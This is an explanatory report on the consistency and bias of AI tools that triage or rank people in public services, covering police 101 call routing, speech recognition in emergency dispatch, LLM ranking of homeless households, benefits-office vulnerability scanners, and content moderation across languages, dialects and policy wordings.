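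Ministers seemed to want a broader system in January 2026, when *Police to use AI chatbot to handle non-emergency calls* (McDonald, 2026) reported that software would assess the risk in each call and decide whether police needed to be involved. The national system that began in August only matches the caller's reason for ringing 101 to a list of likely reasons and redirects calls meant for other bodies, which make up about four million of the 20 million calls a year. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* reports successful pilots in 15 forces and testing to ensure that accents and phrasing don't affect performance. This announcement is unusual in mentioning phrasing, but it gives no figures for the testing.

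Callers to 101 hear how the system has understood their request and can reject that interpretation, which should catch many recognition errors but won't catch a caller's own misjudgment. For instance, someone might report a violent row next door as noise, and the system sends noise complaints elsewhere. The neighbour would then depend on the extra safeguarding questions the system asks when a caller's reason is broad.

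Inside a control room, a tool meant to assist call-takers can also end up assigning priority. If software sets the priority from the type of call, as in Arlington, an AI tool that suggests the type has in effect suggested the priority, and a call-taker under pressure may accept it. When there are more calls than call-takers, the order of the queue determines who waits. Elichai insists that automated triage doesn't decide who gets help, but in the same article he describes it grouping calls about one incident and putting reports of trapped or injured people first. Buyers should look at how a tool changes the queue, whatever the vendor calls it, partly because the EU's AI Act treats software that sets emergency priorities as high-risk.

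### When software mishears the caller

When an LLM works from a call's transcript, speech recognition has already changed the caller's wording unintentionally. The accuracy of speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites an evaluation of five commercial systems in which the rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. For Jamaican Patois, it cites a rate of 89% for the large version of OpenAI's Whisper. A smaller version trained on Patois had a rate of 30%.

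Emergencies probably make this worse. Galbraith and colleagues draw on research suggesting that Caribbean speakers under stress shift from standard English towards creole, the variety the software recognises least well. The software could therefore make many errors transcribing a caller whose house is flooding, even if it makes few when the same person speaks at work.

These errors differ from the rewordings in most framing tests because they can remove facts. They may also interact with the bias that Guey and colleagues found. Demographic cues did not affect the models they tested when a transcript clearly described violence in progress, but did when the transcript was ambiguous. Recognition errors could make a clear transcript ambiguous by garbling key words, and this would happen most often to callers with the least familiar accents. Nobody has tested this combination, since the audit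 used clean written text.

TRIDENT, a design for Caribbean dispatch centres, treats poor speech recognition as a reason for a person to listen. It ranks calls for human dispatchers by three signals: the software's confidence in its transcript, the distress in the caller's voice and the urgency of the content as rated by an LLM (Llama 3 8B). A call with a low-confidence transcript and a distressed voice goes to the front. The content score raises the priority of urgent calls from people who sound calm. A report of children trapped in a fire scores 80 out of 100, even in Patois, while a pothole scores 10.

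Distress is hard to detect from sound alone. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study in which software recognised emotions correctly 63% of the time in laboratory recordings but only 45.6% in real emergency calls. They have not yet tested their own design on emergency calls.

The confidence signal can also miss a single doubtful word. The software assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes down, and TRIDENT counts the transcript as unreliable if the geometric mean of these probabilities is below 0.7. Suppose a sentence has 20 pieces, 19 with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.05. The geometric mean is 0.82, so the transcript passes. If the doubtful piece is the "not" in "he's not breathing", the dispatcher gets no warning to play back the recording.

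## Can AI rank people consistently for housing and benefits?

Emergency centres mostly sort calls into levels, but a housing service with more applicants than homes has to rank people. Many American cities do this through "coordinated entry", in which homeless households answer a questionnaire, a scoring tool turns the answers into points, and caseworkers weigh the points alongside their own judgment. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave real questionnaires from St. Louis to two LLMs and got very different rankings each time they ran the same model. In 2026 the same team ranked the same households again and got much more consistent rankings, even from a model they had used before.

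### Homeless households in St. Louis

The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help between 2021 and 2024. Each household had completed a version of the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire used in over a thousand North American communities. It asks, for example, where the person usually sleeps and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. St. Louis also used a second tool, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score (RMFS).

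The researchers kept these confidential records on their own computers, which restricted them to two small open models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They gave each model two households at a time, and it chose one for transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, while the other got emergency shelter. The 698 families form 243,253 possible pairs, so the team sampled about 40% of them. They then used Rank Centrality to turn the choices into a ranking. In this method, an imaginary walker keeps moving from one household to another that the model preferred, and households are ranked by how much time the walker spends at each.

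The team did all this twice with each model. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, run 1 against run 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against VI-SPDAT (each run) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
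| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (each run) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family near the top of one Llama list could therefore be almost anywhere in the next. Correlations with the RMFS were no better, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16. Breaking tied scores at random barely changed the tools' own rankings, so ties don't explain the mismatch.

Two other things probably do explain part of it. First, a ranking that hardly matches its own rerun can't closely match anything else. Second, the prompt asked whom to prioritise for housing, whereas the VI-SPDAT scores how vulnerable a household is. Someone who wants to give a scarce programme to those it would help most might choose a less vulnerable household, and Llama's slightly negative correlations would fit that reading.

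Pokharel and colleagues also tested how well each ranking predicted which households later received intensive housing support. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen household that got support ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, the RMFS 0.60, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.52 and 0.51 in its two runs. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57, including those from the official tools. The confidence intervals for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap, so the official tool's lead over Llama may be due to chance. Caseworkers can place people only in homes that are vacant at the time, which limits how well any ranking could predict their decisions.

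The answers that drove the rankings also changed between runs. Living in a car moved families in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. Blank answers were among the strongest influences for families and young people. A blank can mean that the person refused to answer or nobody recorded the reply, so an interviewer's habits could move a family up or down the list.

### Larger models and ordinary people

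In another part of the study, the researchers could use commercial models because the data were already public. They took ten pairs of households from an experiment in which Kube and colleagues (2022) asked 458 members of the public to choose who should get transitional housing. Eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, judged each pair ten times.

These models mostly repeated their choice when given the same pair again. But from one pair to the next, they switched between favouring the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness and the one at lower risk. People had done much the same. When given only a risk forecast, each model became consistent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the higher-risk household, while the others favoured the lower-risk one.

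Asking people to predict outcomes before they chose had shifted about a third of them towards the lower-risk household, but the same framing made no substantial difference to the models. Ten pairs are limited evidence, but they show that the erratic changes between runs in the St. Louis rankings came from two small models reading long questionnaires, and that LLMs in general need not behave that way.

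### Counting contradictions

Choosing between people two at a time can produce contradictions. If a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Eve, and Eve ahead of Ana, no ranking can agree with all three choices. Statisticians call such a trio a circular triad. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count these triads with the coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

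ζ = 1 − circular triads ÷ largest possible number of circular triads

For n people, the largest possible number of circular trios is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. They can be counted from each person's number of wins, without inspecting every trio. In any trio that isn't circular, exactly one person beats both of the others. Someone with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 trios, so adding up this figure for everyone gives the number of trios that aren't circular, and the rest are circular.

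Suppose a model makes all ten comparisons among five people. Ana beats Ben, Cal and Dee. Ben beats Cal, Dee and Eve. Cal beats Dee and Eve, Dee beats Eve, and Eve beats Ana. Ana and Ben have three wins each, Cal has two, and Dee and Eve have one each.

- Five people form 10 trios.
- The trios without a contradiction number 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7.
- That leaves 10 − 7 = 3 circular triads.
- The largest possible number is 5 × 24 ÷ 24 = 5.
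- So ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

All three contradictions come from Eve's win over Ana. If Ana had won, the order would be Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve, and ζ would be 1, so one odd choice in ten lowered ζ by 0.6. If the only change to that perfect order had been that the model preferred Ben to Ana, Ben would have come first and ζ would still be 1. The coefficient falls sharply when someone near the bottom beats someone near the top, but it may not change when two people next to each other in the ranking swap places, which is the swap most likely to decide who gets the last home.

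A given value of ζ also means different things in small and large groups. If a model chose by coin flip, a quarter of all trios would be circular on average. Among five people that is 2.5 circular trios, for an average ζ of 0.5, so the 0.4 above is no better than guessing. Among hundreds of people, coin flips would give an average ζ close to zero, because ζ is then roughly 1 minus four times the share of trios that are circular.

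### Consistent in each run, different between runs

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two finished rankings of the same people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Swapping two adjacent people in a ranking of five reverses one of the ten pairs and leaves nine in the same order, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Moving the last person to the front reverses four pairs and leaves six, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. When the AI ranks unchanged cases twice, τ measures how consistent it is between runs, as repeat noise does for single recommendations.

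A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model used a new random order in each run and answered every comparison according to it. Its answers within a run would be consistent, so ζ would always be 1, but its rankings would be unrelated across runs and τ would average zero. Another model might give the ten contradictory answers above in every run. Its ζ would be 0.4 each time, but τ would be 1 because the ranking would never change.

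An LLM that compares each pair of people in a separate prompt can't pick a random order in advance and follow it, because it has no memory of its other answers. But something that stays fixed during a run and changes before the next could have the same effect. For example, if a housing office rewrites its instructions or the supplier updates the model, the new ranking may be as free of contradictions as the old one but put different people first.

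### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

The 2026 study used Llama-3-8B again, along with Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added 500 emergency patients from Beth Israel Deaconess to the St. Louis households and again sampled 40% of pairs.

| | Measure | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | ζ | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.815 |
| | τ | 0.880 | 0.930 | 0.885 |
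| Young people | ζ | 0.917 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| | τ | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.887 |
| Emergency patients | ζ | 0.900 | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| | τ | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

For single adults, too, Llama had the highest ζ (0.929) and Qwen the highest τ, while DeepSeek came last on both. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that looking at only one measure could mislead a buyer. Llama's lead on ζ is solid, since each model's ζ hardly changed between its two runs. Qwen's lead on τ is clear only among families, where it produces the steadier ranking. Each τ comes from a single pair of runs, and among emergency patients the three models are within 0.003 of each other.

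Even in that ranking, with a τ of 0.93, many pairs of families switch order between runs. The share that switches is (1 − τ)/2, or 3.5%, which is about 8,500 pairs among 698 families. For Llama, whose τ is 0.880, about 14,600 pairs switch.

The two measures also respond differently to extra data. In simulations with 30 people, τ rose from about 0.55 when each run used a fifth of the pairs to 1 when both runs used all of them, while the average ζ stayed the same. The researchers therefore suggest that a service begin with 30 people and all 435 comparisons among them. If ζ is low, the model's choices contradict one another, and more comparisons won't fix that. If ζ is high but τ is low, the service needs more comparisons.

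They also argue that LLM errors don't follow the usual pattern, in which a judge mostly confuses people who are close together, because the share of circular trios stayed the same as they looked at larger groups. But they formed the smaller groups by drawing households at random from the full set, and a random draw has the same share of circular trios on average whatever causes the errors. The result supports the 30-person check but doesn't show whether the models confuse only similar households or very different ones too.

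The researchers acknowledge that neither measure would reveal a model that consistently ranks one group too low. A high τ also doesn't mean a ranking is right, and the 2026 paper doesn't compare the new rankings with the VI-SPDAT or with caseworkers' decisions.

### Why did the same model become steadier?

Llama-3-8B ranked the same St. Louis households in both studies. Its two runs correlated at 0.13 to 0.25 in the 2025 study and at 0.88 to 0.92 in the 2026 study. The switch from Spearman's correlation to Kendall's tau doesn't explain the increase, because tau is usually lower for the same two rankings.

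The instructions had changed considerably. The 2025 prompt described the two housing programmes and required only a choice, in a fixed format. The 2026 prompt allowed ties, asked for a short reason, and defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years despite receiving help now. The team repeatedly revised their prompts to make the choices more consistent, and report that asking for a brief explanation helped. Sometimes the explanation supported one household but the formatted answer named the other, so they used another LLM to determine the final choice.

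The 2026 runs also used a low temperature of 0.1, and the two papers describe the ranking calculation slightly differently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the prompt. Still, it would be wrong to cite the 2025 correlations as a fixed property of LLMs, or even of Llama-3-8B. A housing office that wrote its own instructions could get results close to either paper's, and would have to run the ranking twice to find out which.

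Neither study reworded a household's answers. To measure framing sensitivity, a tester could reword some answers, rank everyone again, and check whether τ between the original and new rankings is lower than τ between two runs on the original text.

### What scarcity does to a small change in rank

A reversed pair changes who gets help only if one of the two people is above the cutoff and the other below it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out the chances on either side. In their basic model, an agency sorts people into ranked categories and serves each category in turn until its resources run out. Everyone above the category where that happens has a probability of 1, and everyone below it has a probability of 0. People in the cutoff category itself share what is left:

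probability = remaining places ÷ people in the cutoff category

Suppose a city has 100 flats, with 90 people in the higher categories and 40 in the cutoff category. Ten flats remain for those 40 people, so each has a 25% chance. If a harsher description drops one of them a category, that person's chance falls to zero, and a more alarming description could raise it to 100%. If someone from a lower category jumps above the cutoff, 9 flats remain for the 40, and each person's chance falls to 22.5%. If the agency ranks individuals without categories, moving one place can change a person's chance between 100% and zero.

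When help is scarcer, a larger share of recipients depend on incidental wording for their place. If 700 families are ranked for housing and a change of wording can move a family up or down by at most ten places, the ten families just above the cutoff are at risk of losing a home. They are 3% of recipients if there are 350 homes and 29% if there are 35.

Moon and Guha study differences between groups, where scarcity has a related effect. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. They also apply their model to shelter records from a large North American city, assuming that families always come before single adults. When there is housing for only 5% of people, refugees have a 5.5% chance and others 4.4%, because more of the refugees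 are in families. An official might see this as a gap of about one percentage point, while a single adult who isn't a refugee sees that refugees' chances are about a quarter better.

Their alternative reserves a share of the places for every category, so no one's chance drops to zero at a cutoff. With 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, the refugees' relative advantage halves to 13%. Reserving shares would also soften the effect of a badly worded file, but some people in the neediest category would go without homes while less needy people got them. A lottery within broad categories is a milder option. Except at the edges of a category, it ignores small differences in rank, which the St. Louis rankings give least reason to trust.

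### How a benefits office scans its letters

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to pick out letters and messages that may need a quick reply, though it doesn't use an LLM to rank claimants for housing. It has published records of two such tools under transparency rules for public bodies. One of these, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), covers post not sent on the department's own forms, about 25,000 documents a day.

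Software converts each scanned letter, including any handwriting, to text and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, or financial hardship. Flagged letters go into a daily report, which staff use to open the original scans and decide whether to act. Every other letter gets one of nine everyday labels, such as "change of address".

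Both tools use bart-large-mnli, a Facebook model with about 406 million parameters. It was trained to judge whether one piece of text follows from another, a task called natural language inference, and it doesn't write answers. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) explained how to use such a model to sort texts into categories it has seen no examples of, and *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) describes the same procedure.

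1. The letter becomes the premise, the text that the model takes as given.
2. The software turns each label into a sentence, or hypothesis. "Financial hardship" might become "This letter is about financial hardship."
3. The model reads the letter together with one hypothesis and scores three possibilities: that the letter supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.
4. The software converts the scores for entailment and contradiction into a probability for that label.
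5. It repeats this for every label, then picks the most probable one or flags each label whose probability passes a threshold.

In a common version of step 4, the software ignores the neutral score and calculates

probability = e^(entailment score) ÷ (e^(entailment score) + e^(contradiction score))

Suppose someone writes, "They've stopped my money again and I can't see a way out." The model might compare this with the label "This letter is about suicide" and score entailment at 1.0 and contradiction at 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.69. For the label "The writer feels hopeless", the scores might be 2.5 and −0.5, which gives 0.95. These numbers are invented, but with a threshold of 0.8, the letter would be flagged only under the second label.

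The department's choice of label can therefore matter as much as the claimant's choice of words. DWP adjusted both the thresholds and a set of synonyms for each label. An earlier paper using the same model, *Near-Zero-Shot Suggestion Mining with a Little Help from WordNet* (2021), shows why DWP would need to. The paper describes attempts to find suggestions in text with hypotheses such as "This text is a suggestion." Simple rewordings of the hypotheses gave similar results, dictionary definitions didn't solve the problem either, and the researchers eventually tested each text against many kinds of message.

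Entailment is also a strict standard for detecting that someone needs help. "I haven't eaten since Tuesday" is a good reason to check on someone, but it doesn't entail that the letter is about financial hardship. A match is easier when the claimant names the problem than when they hint at it. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner might write to give her new address. The scanner could pick up the violence if she mentions it, but if she writes only that she "had to leave in a hurry", her letter may end up under "change of address".

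*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on sorting text without examples, using 22 English datasets. It treats bart-large-mnli as the original standard for this technique, but models of that type now improve little as they get larger. The best model, a newer type built to rank search results, averaged 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. None of the datasets contains letters to a benefits office, so the figures don't measure how well the scanner works, but they suggest that sorting text without examples is still error-prone.

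### Fifteen invented letters per theme

Before launch, DWP tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP used the same material to tune the synonyms and thresholds and to measure performance, and reports that the model handled the test set without failure.

That is weak evidence about how often letters are missed. Even if the 15 documents for a theme had been a random sample of real letters not used for tuning, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Invented letters are probably also easier to classify, because someone inventing a letter about debt tends to make the debt obvious.

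After launch, staff reviewed the model's output every day and adjusted the thresholds, which improved precision, the share of flags that are correct. Reviewing flagged letters uncovers false alarms, but finding missed letters also requires reading a sample of those that weren't flagged, and there is no mention of such a sample in the record. There are also no figures for precision or missed letters. According to the record, nobody identified a key risk at any stage. Big Issue quotes Mel Stride, then the minister in charge of the department, as saying that AI could now "automatically identify the most vulnerable people" among each day's letters, but the published tests don't establish this.

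According to the record, the software redacts protected characteristics before the model reads a letter. Disability is a protected characteristic under British equality law, and a long-term mental health condition can count as a disability. But mental health is also one of the themes the scanner looks for, and it is unclear from the record how the software removes information about disability without hiding that theme.

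### Flagging messages by their words

DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025) describes a simpler tool that screens about two million messages a month. People who receive Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, send these messages to their case managers through an online journal. The tool searches each message for particular words and phrases, adds up the weights of those it finds, and converts the total into a probability that the message indicates a risk of harm. If the probability passes a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. The department considered LLMs for this job but doesn't currently use them.

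In 2024 the tool's precision was 15.3% and its recall, the share of urgent messages that it flags, was 79.7%. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it would flag 797 and miss 203. It would also flag about 4,400 messages that weren't urgent. That many false alarms are hard to avoid when urgent messages are rare, and they may be acceptable if the tool catches more urgent messages as a result.

However, the recall figure probably overstates the share of urgent messages that the tool catches, which PublicTechnology puts at about four-fifths. The department built and tested the tool on messages that staff had flagged by hand, and staff had flagged only messages containing certain key words. An urgent message without those words counted as not urgent, so the tool could miss it without lowering its recall. Thousands of such examples trained the tool to treat messages without the key words as not urgent.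 Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been urgent messages that staff never flagged.

Unlike an LLM, a tool of this kind gives the same result each time it processes the same text. The developers also removed punctuation and emojis, so exclamation marks shouldn't matter. Spelling does matter, because a search for "suicidal" won't find "suisidal" unless someone has allowed for the error. The developers removed very rare words and phrases, which probably included many unusual misspellings. They also removed common "stop words". Many standard lists of these include "not", and a tool that dropped it could treat "I am not safe" and "I am safe" alike.

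DWP names non-standard spelling as a risk. It is most likely to affect people who already struggle to deal with DWP, such as the claimant who told Amnesty International UK that she was "quite illiterate" and couldn't open the letters DWP sent to her phone. DWP could measure the effect by taking messages that the tool flags, adding realistic spelling mistakes, and counting how many are no longer flagged.

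### Does a flag decide anything?

The department says neither tool decides who is entitled to benefits. In its record for the scanner, it adds that the output doesn't affect the amount of any payment, and gives this as the reason there is no appeals process. Staff decide what to do about each flag. They still read and answer every journal message, and can add or remove flags themselves. Before the journal tool existed, flagging by hand took more than 24 hours, so many people in danger now probably get a faster reply.

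Even if all of that is true, a person without a flag can still wait longer, because case managers use flags to decide what to read first. At the tool's 2024 precision, someone whose urgent message goes unflagged may wait behind several people whose flagged messages weren't urgent. The delay hardly matters for a request to update bank details, but a reply to someone at risk of suicide may come too late, whatever it says about entitlement.

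How much longer people wait depends on how quickly staff get through the unflagged messages. A missed flag would add a few hours to the wait if case managers cleared their messages every day, but it could add days if there were a backlog. The department's records give no waiting times, but staff time is short. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) links understaffing to poor support and inappropriate sanctions.

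IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing a model that picks out claims for review. The department again says that staff will make all the decisions. Unlike in the earlier trial, the burden falls on the claimants who are flagged, because they have to go through the review.

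## Do AI moderators treat the same content alike when its wording changes?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scans letters to find people who need a quick reply. Social media platforms scan posts partly for the same reason, to decide which reports a human reviewer sees first, but they also decide whether each post breaks a rule or can stay up.

The order of reports matters most when someone may be in danger. Suppose three reports arrive together: a man has posted that he knows where his ex-partner is staying, a teenager has written that "nobody will have to put up with me after tonight", and an adult has asked a child to move to a private chat. None of the posts contains a word like "kill" or "suicide", so software that relies on explicit words could rank all three below a crude joke. How soon the ex-partner and the child get help therefore depends on how someone else worded a post.

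A model can also slow this queue without ranking posts. If it allows some posts, flags others as violations and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, each extra doubtful post adds to their work.

### The same post in English and Tamil

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, built a moderation system and gave it 3,017 short texts, each in three versions: English, Tamil and a mixture of the two. Their main model, mBERT, is a small multilingual classifier that predates LLMs and gives each text a risk score between 0 and 1. The system allowed texts below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. The researchers had trained the model and set both thresholds using only English examples.

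| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Action differs from English | – | 27% | 56% |

The system was more cautious with the mixed versions. It let through less hate, but it flagged more harmless texts and sent more than twice as many to review. It passed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English, for example, but flagged the mixed version. Of the harmless texts that passed in English, though, only 1.5% were flagged in the mixed version, while 34% went to review. Most of the affected writers would therefore face a delay, as would everyone else in the queue if the platform had hired only enough reviewers for the English versions.

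Random variation between runs can't explain these flips, because mBERT, like DWP's journal tool, gives the same text the same score every time. Changes in meaning during translation may explain some of them. For example, the hateful sentence "People with mental health problems are a great source of entertainment" became one meaning roughly "people with mental health issues are fun". Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues inspected 500 pairs and discarded about a quarter of their generated texts, but this pair still appears among their published examples.

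Of the two other classifiers tested, MetaHateBERT changed its action in 61% of pairs, and its false flags rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. HateBERT never changed its action because it sent every text to review.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test of LLMs that avoids the translation problem by leaving the comment untouched. The researchers put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, someone commented", before harmless comments. They varied only the topic, which was politics, the workplace, Democrats, Republicans or something neutral. This systematically changed whether models rated the same comment toxic, though a harmless comment doesn't become abusive because it's about politics. The test used one template and a handful of topics, so it can't show how common the problem is.

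### African American English

Concern about dialect in moderation predates today's LLMs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes research from 2019 in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five datasets. The training labels were part of the cause, since annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. These studies mostly compared tweets by different people, so the tweets may also have differed in topic.

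The bias persists in that generation of software. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested the classifier toxic-bert and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. A higher score changes the outcome only when it crosses the platform's threshold, so a platform using toxic-bert wouldn't necessarily remove 1.8 times as many posts.

Newer tests also find dialect bias in LLMs, though mostly in tasks other than moderation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American text and often preferred the mainstream version. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open LLMs tended to continue African American English text in standard English, especially after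 double negatives such as "ain't nobody". On moderation, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which automated detection of harmful content disproportionately flagged the dialect even without any mention of race.

A platform would learn more from measuring how often its own moderator's decision changes between matched posts in the two dialects. None of these studies reports this rate for a current LLM.

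### How moderation differs from medicine

Moderators sometimes have to judge tone itself, unlike in medical triage, where a blocked artery is equally dangerous however the patient describes it. Making a post more polite in a test might therefore change whether it breaks the rules. It might not, because a post can be harmful without rude words. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word. The open model OLMo-2-7B let it through. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless post about coming out to one's parents, perhaps because it mentioned a sexual identity.

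People also reword posts to get around the rules. A misspelling is usually an accident in a patient's message but may be a disguise in a drug advert. Meta (2026) names drug sales and scams as areas where people constantly change tactics, and says its newer AI can adapt to code words, slang and emoji. Flip rates understate this problem because someone evading a rule can keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the moderator, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

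Finally, moderation decisions usually can't be checked against a later event. Jarrett's team could see which emergency patient deteriorated, but no later event will show whether a joke was hateful. Meta checks its removals by having people label a sample again, sometimes with a third person to settle disagreements. As with nurses' triage levels, if these reviewers share a bias with the model, its biased decisions count as correct. Threats and self-harm posts can have a later outcome, but the platform may never learn of it.

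Careful rereading doesn't always settle which moderation decision is better, either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers examined posts on which two models disagreed, and each chose the better decision. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

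### Slurs reclaimed by their targets

People sometimes reclaim a slur for their own group as a sign of pride or friendship, so the same word can appear in an attack and in a greeting. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight LLM systems and Perspective API, an older toxicity-scoring service that is closing, on 300 posts that each contained a slur for Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

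The systems agreed poorly with the community majority, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. On the slur for Black people, no system scored above 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, scores slightly below zero are hard to distinguish from chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, which was designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

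The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models no surrounding context. A post that is clearly affectionate when a group member writes it can be ambiguous when the author's identity is unknown.

Adding definitions improved GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. When the researchers gave ShieldGemma a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the statement helped the model tell the two uses apart a little, though Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform and say it didn't help. The statement also made real abuse more likely to get through.

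A slur is evidence that a post is either an attack or talk within the targeted group, so it isn't incidental wording, even though it doesn't establish which of the two the post is. If a platform allows reclaimed use, replacing the slur with "friend" in an affectionate post shouldn't change the decision, but keeping the slur and changing "me and my" to "you and your" might well change it. The hardest cases are those where the meaning depends only on the author's identity and the text doesn't reveal it. A platform could try to infer the author's race or sexuality from their profile, but many users would object to that more than to a wrongly removed post.

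Even then, the answer might not be clear. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of the posts, emphasises that attitudes to reclaimed language differ within communities, and a majority vote hides those differences.

### Different models and differently worded rules

Hu gave thirteen models the same instructions and the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The table shows five of the models.

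| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Whether a post stays up can therefore depend on which model the platform uses. Even if a platform only replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the newer model in the same family, it would remove more harmless posts and catch more harmful ones under the same rules.

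The choice of model also affects which posts human reviewers see. A common approach is to send them the decisions in which the model has least confidence. When Hu simulated this for the least confident half of the items, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's was still 24.7%, because it often had high confidence in wrong decisions. Confidence is also a poor guide to urgency. A model may have high confidence that a death threat breaks the rules and low confidence about a sarcastic joke, so a queue that starts with the least confident decisions would put the joke first.

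Hu then reworded the instructions for four models on three sets of items. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and item set, the model kept its overall tendency to flag too much or too little. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that tendency in four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. The rewording result is encouraging, but a stable overall tendency can hide changed decisions on individual posts.

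Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on posts from the social network Bluesky. They varied how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt included, from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words with principles and detailed rules. (Meta's policy has more than 26,000 words.) Between versions of the prompt, 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same.

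That overstates how steady the models are, because only 2.7% of random posts broke the rules and models allowed most posts under any version. Detailed rules also roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Suppose a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 under the short policy and only 40 of those under the long one. 96% of its decisions stay the same, but half of the posts it originally flagged are now allowed. Some of that change is desirable, since a longer policy contains exceptions that a short one leaves out, and the models' decisions did become more accurate.

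Switching from written rules to examples is closer to a change of presentation. When the researchers replaced the rules with typical posts that Bluesky had already moderated, GPT-5.6 caught 88% of violations among the random posts, up from 58%, while Gemini 3.5 stayed at 67%. That sample had only about 27 violations, so GPT-5.6's gain amounts to about eight posts.

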